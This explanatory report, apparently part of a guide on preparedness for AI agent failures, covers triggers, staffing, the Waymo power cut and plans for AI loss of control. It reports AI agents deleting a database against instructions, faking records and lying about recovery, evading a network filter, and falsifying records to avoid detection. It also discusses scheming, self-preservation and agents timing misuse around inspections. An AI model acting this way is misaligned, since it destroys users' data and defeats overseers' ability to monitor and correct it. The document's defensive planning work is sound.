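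The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell found a clear political signpost when it was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field. Shell assumed that gas prices would hold, but they could fall if European countries dropped an informal limit of 35 percent on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Its planners therefore identified people who might lead a Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. This success story is told with hindsight and doesn't show how many other signposts turned out to be useless. Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, so they ask whether planners find it useful, which is a fairly weak test.

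Some assumptions fail without warning. Dewar and colleagues cite the anti-tank weapons that surprised one side in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and conclude that planners should hedge against such failures immediately. The operator would likewise get no warning of the rare failure that could close the business, so the limits on payments have to be in place from the first day.

### Planning the routes between actions

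A signpost can show that the current plan is failing, but the operator also needs to know what it can do next. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat published in 2013, is a method for planning those next steps. Planners list the possible actions, work out the conditions in which each would stop being good enough, and draw the routes from one action to another on a diagram like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends where it stops working, and the stations mark where planners can switch to another line.

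Suppose the operator's central pool can answer 10 incidents a day, or 20 with temporary staff. If the operator also restricts the agent to its simplest tasks, and this halves the number of incidents, the same staff can cope with conditions that would otherwise have produced 40 a day. If conditions would produce more than 40, the operator withdraws the agent.

Because these limits are conditions rather than dates, the supplier and a site manager can use the same map even if the supplier thinks the rate will take five years to reach 20 a day and the site manager expects it within six months. The map also shows which actions would close off a route. For example, if the operator dismisses everyone who can take bookings by hand, it can no longer withdraw the agent quickly.

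### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency first published in 2012, applies this approach to flooding in London and the surrounding estuary. The estuary's largest defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that closes against high tides. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* explains that the planners started from causes of change, such as the climate, and chose indicators for each, such as the sea level. For each indicator they set thresholds at which somebody would have to act, listed the possible actions and estimated how long each would take to plan and build.

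*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the main thresholds from the 2012 plan. The water levels are in metres above the standard British reference level, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year.

| Threshold | Work to finish before the estuary reaches it |
|---|---|
| Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise upstream defences by 0.5 m, and later by another 0.5 m |
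| Water level at Southend above 5.24 m | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Water level at the Barrier above 6.5 m | Improve or replace the Barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m |

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the Barrier becomes less reliable if it closes too often to be maintained properly, which is why there is a limit on closures. Higher defences upstream let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides, which reduces the number of closures. Because the threshold is an average, one stormy winter with 50 closures wouldn't reach it.

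The work has to be finished before the water reaches the threshold, so the decision has to come much earlier. According to the Environment Agency's *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk*, the agency expects the Barrier to protect London until 2070 but will choose its successor by 2040. The water will probably still be well below the threshold in 2040, so the agency will have to act on a projection of its level 30 years later. An adaptive plan therefore still needs forecasts, but only as far ahead as its slowest action takes to complete.

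The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update brought forward the deadline for adapting the upstream defences by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision about the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency kept all the options for the Barrier open.

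This is good evidence that a public body can keep watching its signposts for a decade and change its schedule as a result. It isn't yet evidence that the agency will build a new barrier on time, since the most expensive decision is still to come. Even the update, which the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) promised for 2022, didn't appear until April 2023. A delay of a few months hardly matters when there are 30 years to build, but the operator may have less than three weeks to act.

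### Setting a trigger

The operator's daily count is a useful signpost, but it varies so much by chance that one bad day is weak evidence of a change. A cumulative-sum chart combines the evidence from several days. Suppose the operator wants to detect a doubling, from 6.7 incidents a day to 13.3. It keeps a running score S and updates it with each day's count x:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − 9.6).

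The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later increase. The 9.6 is the increase in the daily rate, 6.67, divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Only counts above it are more likely at the doubled rate than at the ordinary one.

In normal conditions the score tends to fall by about 3 a day, so it stays near zero. After the incident rate doubles, the score rises by about 3.7 a day, and with a threshold of 15 the chart typically signals after about four days. For example, if the score is zero and the next four days bring 14, 11, 16 and 13 incidents, it rises to 4.4, 5.8, 12.2 and 15.6, and the operator acts on the fourth day.

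A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the signal. The table's limits on false alarms are averages and assume that incidents occur independently.

| Threshold | Typical delay after a doubling | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 2 days | At most one a month |
| 10 | About 3 days | At most one in two and a half years |
| 15 | About 4 days | At most one in 80 years |
| 20 | 5 to 6 days | At most one in 2,500 years |

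Raising the threshold by one point delays the signal by about six hours and roughly doubles the time between false alarms. That would be a good trade-off if the operator could act immediately.

At 13.3 incidents a day, a pool that can answer ten falls behind by 3.3 a day. If the operator can tolerate 50 unanswered incidents, it has 15 days from the doubling. If temporary staff take ten days to arrive, the chart has five days to signal. The signal comes too late about one time in four with a threshold of 15 and about one time in ten with a threshold of 10, but the lower threshold also leads the operator to call for staff unnecessarily every few years. If the staff took 15 days to arrive, no threshold would be low enough, and the operator would have to hire them in advance or choose a faster action. Restricting the agent to simple tasks takes an hour, so the operator could wait for much stronger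 evidence before doing that.

The time and money wasted on a false alarm matter too. At a score of 5, the operator might have an engineer read the day's logs, which wastes little time if nothing is wrong. It can wait until a score of 10 to bring in the temporary staff.

The chart is much less reliable if incidents come in bursts. If each corrupted file spoils four bookings, a threshold of 15 will produce a false alarm every couple of months. To make false alarms as rare as before, the operator would need a threshold of 60, and a doubling would then take about 16 days to detect. Counting each burst as one event and adjusting the chart to match works better.

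The chart is also designed to detect a doubling and is slow to detect smaller changes. To detect a 50% rise, to ten incidents a day, the operator should subtract 8.2 instead of 9.6. If false alarms are kept about as rare as in the original chart, detecting that rise will still take about two weeks. An operator that needs to know sooner has to accept more false alarms or find a signpost that changes earlier, such as the share of tasks that fit no known type.

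The operator should also decide in advance when to stop the extra measures. There are about 47 incidents in an ordinary week and about 93 in a week at the doubled rate, so the operator could release the temporary staff after a week with fewer than 68. Without such a rule, people who want to release the staff will have to argue with people who fear another increase.

### Warning signs for loss of control

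Some failures of AI systems are too serious for the operator to wait for a trend. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, adapt a method that intelligence services used in the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of them. There are seven indicators:

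- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goal while it appears to comply;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training;
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use.

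They combine these into warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, people can no longer correct the system.

The levels are useful for explaining the problem to politicians, but too vague to serve as triggers. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. As an isolated incident, this belongs at Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect it with deception, self-preservation and scheming, and one of the signs of Level 4 is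 a single case with three indicators. The wording doesn't make clear whether a case must show all the signs of a level or only one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also take no position on which level applies today.

Counting incidents without dividing by the amount of use causes another problem. If the operator expands from 200 sites to 2,000, it will see ten times as many incidents from an unchanged agent, and an isolated incident may start to look like a pattern. The levels also lack specific actions, which the institute plans to cover in later publications. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. This is the lead-time problem again, and it suggests the important actions belong at Levels 2 and 3.

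Several of the indicators are also easy to fake, because a system that schemes or deceives may hide the evidence. Unauthorised access to resources is a better signpost, since it leaves traces in network records that the operator can keep out of the agent's reach. The operator could decide that if the agent at one site connects even once to an unapproved address, it will stop that agent within the hour while staff check the other 199 sites, without needing to know whether the agent was scheming.

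### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

The largest AI developers have set thresholds at which they have to strengthen a model's safeguards. Anthropic defines AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical levels of risk, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one of these if tests show, for example, that it can help with serious cyberattacks. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the developers' policies with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

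The part of that description about Anthropic comes from its 2023 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge to pause is most needed in a close race, because the company then has the strongest reasons to carry on, although a company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage while its rivals continue.

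In 2026 OpenAI acted on a threshold it had set beforehand, but it was still strengthening its controls as it went. In August it announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stronger controls. In September it confirmed the Critical rating and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

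The broader pauses look improvised. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the old ones had presumably not covered the situation.

In September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India connects the pause with an agent that got round a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connects it with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to incidents. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself will decide when the pause ends.

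OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Testing before release is a checkpoint that a developer sets in advance, but outsiders can't tell from this report whether OpenAI had also decided beforehand what failure rate would make it hold the model back.

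In these few cases, a written pledge was neither necessary nor sufficient for a pause, but that is a weak reason to improvise. Before the Hugging Face attack, a rule to stop any test in which agents communicated despite being forbidden to would have overridden the on-call staff's advice that OpenAI could continue.

### Signposts that several organisations share

Mengesha argues that a coordination gap would remain even if every developer kept its own commitments. Each policy applies to one company and treats each type of danger separately. None has an explicit trigger for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory, or for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself further. The signposts are mostly the company's own test results, not measures of harm in the outside world. In an emergency, companies and governments would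 have to discuss their plans for the first time or act without knowing what the others intend.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe a set of possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response plan with a threshold for acting, the action they would take and the resources set aside for it. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts, such as two companies that each expect the other to act first. Participants might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own threshold was met.

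Nobody has tested this proposal on AI, and the support for it comes from other fields. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, countries have to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. A registry could reduce uncertainty about what others will do, though not about where the threshold is.

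Companies have reasons to resist publishing triggers. A published trigger reduces their freedom to respond to competitors, and a badly chosen one causes either false alarms that damage its credibility or missed warnings. Mengesha also admits that organisations could file impressive plans that they are unable or unwilling to carry out. Anthropic's changed pledge suggests that filings would be easy to withdraw without bonds or some other penalty. Filings would still be useful if companies had to announce withdrawals, because other companies could then stop relying on them.

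The operator can do something similar on a small scale with its supplier, its bank and the site managers. It can ask what would lead the supplier to withdraw a model and how much notice the supplier would give. If the supplier might switch the agent off overnight, the operator needs people who can take bookings at 200 sites the next morning. It should also agree with the bank on who will block payments if the agent starts sending them to the wrong accounts, and make sure whoever receives the alarm at three in the morning has authority to act on it.

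## Preparing a response when the location is unknown

Whoever receives the alarm will know that something has gone wrong, but probably not why. A response that depends on the cause can't start until somebody has found that cause. Emergency planners therefore use all-hazards planning, which means preparing functions that are useful whatever has happened, such as raising the alarm, moving people to safety and restoring power.

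China uses the same four phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A national standards committee has adopted them for AI emergencies too, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what the threat will be or when it will come.

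### Five functions that serve any cause

| Function | What it means for an AI agent | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that incidents are rising, or that one is serious | Counts from records the agent can't change |
| Identify | Find out which sites, tools and versions are involved | A current list of what runs where |
| Contain | Stop the harm from growing | Switches for one site, one tool and all sites |
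| Inform | Tell site staff, customers, the bank and the supplier | Phone numbers that somebody answers at night |
| Restore | Undo the damage and restart safely | Backups, and a log of every change the agent made |

The operator doesn't have to follow this order. Its agent does about 1,400 tasks an hour. Suppose a faulty update makes it misfile one record in ten, and the alarm comes after half an hour. If staff stop the agent immediately, they have about 70 wrong records to correct, compared with about 350 if they first spend two hours finding the cause. While the agent is stopped, people must do or postpone 1,400 tasks an hour. That is probably acceptable for haircuts, but stopping some systems does harm, and their operators need to know more before they stop them.

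The amount of work lost in restoring a backup depends on how quickly someone detects the fault. If a fault has gone unnoticed for ten days, the last clean backup is ten days old, and using it would discard about 1,700 tasks at each site, most of them correct. With a log of the agent's changes, staff can reverse the wrong ones and keep the rest.

The operator still needs specific instructions for the few severe incidents it can foresee, because general functions don't cover everything. For example, a switch will stop further wrong payments, but recovering the money requires an arrangement with the bank.

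### How many teams to keep

Suppose each incident occupies one response team for a day. The operator has 6.7 incidents a day on average, but seven teams would fall short on about a third of days. One shared pool needs 13 teams to meet demand on 99 percent of days.

The operator could instead divide its sites into ten equal regions, each with its own teams. Each region has an incident every day and a half on average. Two teams would be enough on 97 percent of days, so each region needs three to reach 99 percent, and the operator needs 30 in total.

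| Arrangement | Teams | Chance of a shortage somewhere on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| One shared pool | 13 | 0.9% |
| Ten regions with three teams each | 30 | 4.8% |
| Ten regions with four teams each | 40 | 0.6% |

The regions have more than twice as many teams as the pool, but a shortage occurs in at least one region about five times as often as in the pool, because an idle team in one region can't help a busy one in another. The regions would need 40 teams to match the pool's overall reliability. The pool of ten in the earlier trigger example would handle all of a day's new incidents about 92 percent of the time. On other days, some incidents would wait until the next day.

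These figures assume that incidents are independent, that any team can deal with any incident and that travel takes no time. Travel time is negligible if staff can correct the agent's records from anywhere. If somebody has to visit the site and the journey adds half a day to each incident, an average of ten teams will be busy and the pool will need 18. It would also need 18 if travel took no time but incidents rose to 300 a month. Pooling still takes fewer teams than staffing ten regions separately, but a customer may wait hours for a team to arrive.

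### Where to put the teams

If a team has to arrive within an hour, the operator can begin with what geographers call the location set covering problem. UCGIS's *Location and Service Area Problems* defines it as finding the smallest number of facilities that can serve an entire area. Often the budget doesn't stretch to that number. Church and ReVelle (1974), in *The maximal covering location problem*, therefore fix the number of facilities and find the locations that cover the most people. With incidents in place of people, the problem is to maximise

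Σ aᵢyᵢ, summed over all sites i,

subject to these constraints:

- Σ xⱼ ≥ yᵢ for each site i, summed over the bases j in Nᵢ
- Σ xⱼ = p, summed over all possible bases j
- every xⱼ and yᵢ is either 0 or 1.

Here aᵢ is the expected number of incidents at site i, and Nᵢ is the set of possible bases within an hour of it. The variable xⱼ is 1 if the operator opens base j, and yᵢ is 1 if site i counts as covered. Under the first constraint, a site counts as covered only if at least one open base is within an hour. The second sets the number of open bases at p.

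The operator needs to know how incidents divide between sites over time, not where the next one will happen. If the earlier comparison of variance and mean shows no lasting differences between sites, the operator can use the number of tasks at each site instead.

Suppose 60 of the 200 monthly incidents occur in the north, 50 in the centre, 40 in the east, 30 in the south and 20 in the west. There are three possible bases.

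| Base | Districts within an hour | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | North, centre | 110 |
| Station | Centre, east, south | 120 |
| Airport | East, south, west | 90 |

An operator that can afford only one base should choose the station, which covers 60 percent of incidents. The harbour and the airport together cover all incidents, so they are the best choice if it can afford two. Opening the station first and adding the harbour later would cover only 90 percent, so the operator should decide how many bases it will eventually have before it opens any.

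*On the Maximal Covering Location Problem and the Generalized Assignment Problem* describes a useful addition, an upper limit on everyone's service time. The operator could cover as many incidents as possible within an hour while keeping every site within three hours of a base.

The basic model counts a site as covered even if every team at its base is busy. *The Maximal Covering Location Problem with Capacities on Total Workload* adds limits on how much work each base can take, but these make the problem substantially harder to solve. The staffing calculation is enough for this small example. The harbour would need nine teams and the airport eight, and one or the other would run short about as often as the single pool of 13. Putting every site within an hour of help would therefore take four extra teams.

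### When every site needs help at once

Both calculations fail if a faulty update causes an incident at all 200 sites in one morning. Thirteen teams would need more than two weeks to deal with 200 incidents if they did nothing else, and about a month if the usual incidents kept arriving. Every site would still be within an hour of a base, but the teams there would be busy.

A common cause can disable backups as well as overwhelm teams. Suppose the remote shutdown and its backup, phoning site staff, each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each method's failures come from a network fault that disables both, both will fail about one time in 1,000. Adding a third method that uses the same network would hardly reduce that rate.

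### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). The power cut knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the lights were out.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

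Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that it detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help.

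KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars. According to Waymo's figures, this was the number of stops, not cars, and each car stopped about twice on average. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve about 60 cars. Even a few badly placed cars did serious harm. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes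 on hold.

Waymo had a shared pool much like the operator's. According to KQED, it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. A shared pool is efficient when cars request help at different times, but during the power cut, a safety measure designed for a single uncertain car put hundreds of cars in the same queue at once.

The operator could create this problem for itself. If its agents ask staff to confirm one task in 100, and each confirmation takes five minutes, the requests take about 28 hours of work a day, which requires three to four staff. If a software company then renames a field and the agents start asking about one task in five, the work rises to about 560 hours a day, which requires 70 staff. Sending every agent the new field name would remove most of those requests.

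### Which reserve would have helped

Extra towing crews would have helped with the 60 or so cars that people had to retrieve, and where those crews were stationed would have mattered. But most of the stopped cars didn't need towing. More remote staff would have shortened the queue if they could have started within the 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension.

The most useful reserve would probably have been a way to instruct the whole fleet at once, because a single instruction, unlike a reserve of staff, works as well for 800 cars as for eight. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director who says the company can now tell its cars about a regional power cut, so they don't need to ask for help at dark junctions. The company has also added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark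 traffic lights.

The emergency services needed a phone line that the surge couldn't block. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting them to a person within 30 seconds. Waymo had about five hours of warning between the first traffic lights going dark and the surge. It began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. It could have used the time to withdraw more cars from the area or call in staff, although until 5 p.m. it had little sign that its cars would struggle at the junctions.

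Most of the evidence about the stops comes from Waymo, which has an interest in how people interpret them. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how much difference extra staff would have made.

Clearing the cars also required coordination. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to move certain cars first. That is hard to do if remote staff handle each car separately.

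Waymo's cars were stranded again on 4 July 2026, for a different reason. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo said in a statement quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion.

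Instructions for dark traffic lights don't help when roads are closed, but towing crews and a way to keep more cars from entering the area help in both cases. In March, the city's fire and emergency departments had recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, but the company's representative wouldn't commit to this at the hearing. The connection could have kept cars away from both jams without anyone having to predict a power cut or a fireworks display.

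### If the agent reacts to inspections

So far, incidents have not depended on where people look, but a fixed rota is a poor choice if an agent, or somebody misusing it, can learn the inspection schedule. If auditors visit ten of the 200 sites each working day, always in the same order, each site goes unobserved for 19 working days between visits. Somebody who knows the order can misuse the agent just after a visit.

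If the operator draws ten sites at random each day, every site has a 5 percent chance of a visit, even if auditors were there the day before. Misuse that lasts 14 working days then has about a 50 percent chance of coinciding with a visit. But about 72 sites will go a whole month without one, so the operator can also use a rota, which is better for finding faults that don't react to auditors.

Game theorists study this problem as a security game, in which a defender chooses inspection probabilities and an attacker who knows them chooses a target. Suppose one inspector must protect a clinic, where misuse would cost $20,000, and a shop, where it would cost $10,000. If the inspector always goes to the clinic, the attacker chooses the shop and the operator loses $10,000. If the inspector goes to the clinic on a random two-thirds of days and to the shop on the rest, the expected loss is about $6,700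 whichever target the attacker chooses. This assumes that an inspection always prevents the loss.

The operator also has to keep each day's draw secret. Its agent manages calendars, so the auditors' appointments shouldn't be in a calendar it can read.

### Plans for losing control of an AI system

An AI system that escapes its operator's control may be running on computers that nobody has identified, so responders may not have a list of possible sites. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and on criteria for detecting them. It also recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare rapid,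 flexible ways to contain a system.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concentrates on containment. An AI system needs computers, networks and power, and responders can cut these off without understanding its plans. For accidents, such as agents that react to one another too fast for people to intervene, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall sharply. For a system that deliberately resists control, it recommends authorised steps of increasing severity, each staying in force until somebody verifies that the threat is over.

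He sorts the measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects at most a single data centre, and often the developer can act alone.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, such as by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as power on a wide scale. It could harm billions of people, so he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control for good, and requires approval at the highest political level.

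Zhang and colleagues put more weight on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of danger.

| Plan | Ready in advance | Who acts | How fast | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Shared criteria, escalation procedures, containment measures | Developers, with governments coordinating | Rapidly, once there are agreed triggers | Whether containment works if a system already controls many resources |
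| Gruetzemacher | Circuit breakers and a series of authorised shutdowns | Automatic systems, developers, then governments | Automatically for accidents, after authorisation for hostile systems | Detection, verification and cooperation between countries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Danger thresholds, with a safeguard for each | Developers, under rules set by regulators | Before release, then at set intervals | Whether the tests reveal a danger in time |

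The legal deadlines Zhang and colleagues list are for reporting incidents, and they are long compared with the incidents themselves. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. Reports filed within these deadlines can help other companies prepare, but responders have to contain the incident before most reports arrive.

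Responders need to know whether an incident is an accident or a hostile act to choose between Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers and escalation, but he leaves detection and verification out of his framework. The Hugging Face attack had features of both. Hundreds of agents coordinated in a way nobody had intended, which he would class as an accident, but some also falsified records to avoid detection. If responders mistake a hostile system for an accident, they may restart it too soon. Mistaking an accident for an attack could keep useful services off for weeks. A reasonable compromise is to stop the system automatically and have people check it before any restart, even if the incident looks like an accident.

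He also recommends that the system disconnect by default if a circuit breaker is compromised. That suits a booking agent, but stopping can cause harm, as stationary taxis did in San Francisco. For a car, the safe default is to pull over out of traffic. The operator's agent should likewise finish or cancel a payment before it stops, so that no customer pays for a booking that doesn't exist.

His rule for when to act could lead to delay as well. He suggests using a class of containment once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would. Suppose an incident has cost $1 million, its total cost is doubling every hour, and a network shutdown would cost $100 million. Responders would wait almost seven hours, and the incident and shutdown together would cost $200 million. An immediate shutdown would have kept the combined cost to $101 million, but would have wasted $100 million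 if the incident was about to end by itself. Responders should therefore compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage they expect if they wait, although that damage is hardest to forecast early in an incident.

Nobody has used any of these plans against a real loss of control on the scale they describe. Circuit breakers work in stock markets and nuclear reactors, where engineers can measure a price or a temperature and know what level is dangerous. Somani and colleagues found that nobody has agreed on such a threshold for loss of control over AI. The operator does have a suitable measure for some of its own risks. For example, it can ask its bank to block the agent's payments automatically if their total in any hour exceeds the highest hourly total of the past year, and to unblock them only when a named person asks by phone.

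## Testing the plan and scoring the forecasts

The arrangement with the bank works only if the named person answers the phone and knows when to agree. The operator can check this before an emergency with a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would respond talk through an invented incident. The operator can also test its forecasts by writing them down in advance and scoring them afterwards.

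### How to build an exercise

An exercise needs a scenario, a role for each participant, information that arrives in stages, decisions with a time limit, and a review. The operator might use the faulty update that makes the agent misfile one record in ten as the scenario. The participants would be a site manager, the engineer on call, the manager who can stop the agent, and two people who play the bank and the supplier. A facilitator who knows the whole story hands out the information.

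At the start, the site manager learns only that four customers have complained. After 15 minutes, the facilitator adds that ten other sites have the same problem, and after 30 minutes that the supplier isn't answering its phone. Each time, the group has ten minutes to decide whether to stop the agent and whom to tell. In a real incident, the agent would add about 23 wrong records during a ten-minute discussion.

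In the review, the participants look for what delayed them. Perhaps the manager thought she needed the director's permission, or nobody had the bank's after-hours phone number. The operator assigns somebody to fix each problem by a set date, then repeats the exercise.

### An attack by an unknown party

RAND uses this design in its Day After AGI exercises. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could match people at every intellectual task, though definitions differ. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

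In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

The four groups had 50 members in total: seven current or former senior government leaders, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between groups. Nine of the 12 people in the third group were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had worked in government.

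In every run, the participants' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to act forcefully to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so, as in all-hazards planning, they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

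The participants wanted to shut down the most vulnerable systems, but they didn't know which those were or whether the government could shut them down. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Participants also said they lacked plans for targeted shutdowns and rapid international cooperation, as well as rules for fighting an AI agent.

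### Debating what counts as a crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

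The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They also didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. The operator could have the same difficulty if only the manager who chose the agent can stop it. That is another reason to set triggers in advance and give somebody else the authority to act on them.

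### What an exercise can show

If nobody in a tabletop exercise knows who may order a shutdown, the real plan has a gap, even if the scenario is unlikely. But the exercise can't show how likely the scenario is or how an AI system would behave, because its designers invented the scenario and the system's behaviour. RAND's participants wanted to better understand a rogue agent's psychology partly because the designers had given them an agent that wouldn't communicate.

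The exercises also show which capabilities participants wanted, but these may not be the ones that would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest testing this by giving future participants some of the missing capabilities, such as a quick way to identify the attacker.

A few small groups can easily overlook a problem. All four groups proposed responses that required coordination with companies and other countries, but only one group pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised the world's communications networks. If a typical group has a one in four chance of noticing such a problem, four groups will all miss it about 32 percent of the time, and ten groups about 6 percent.

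The operator also needs live drills, because talking about a shutdown switch doesn't test it. As with clean tests of the agent, 20 successful drills in a row still leave an upper limit of about 14 percent on the shutdown's failure rate. The weekly tests at five sites would reduce that limit to about 1 percent after a year without a failure.

### Plans that only reassure

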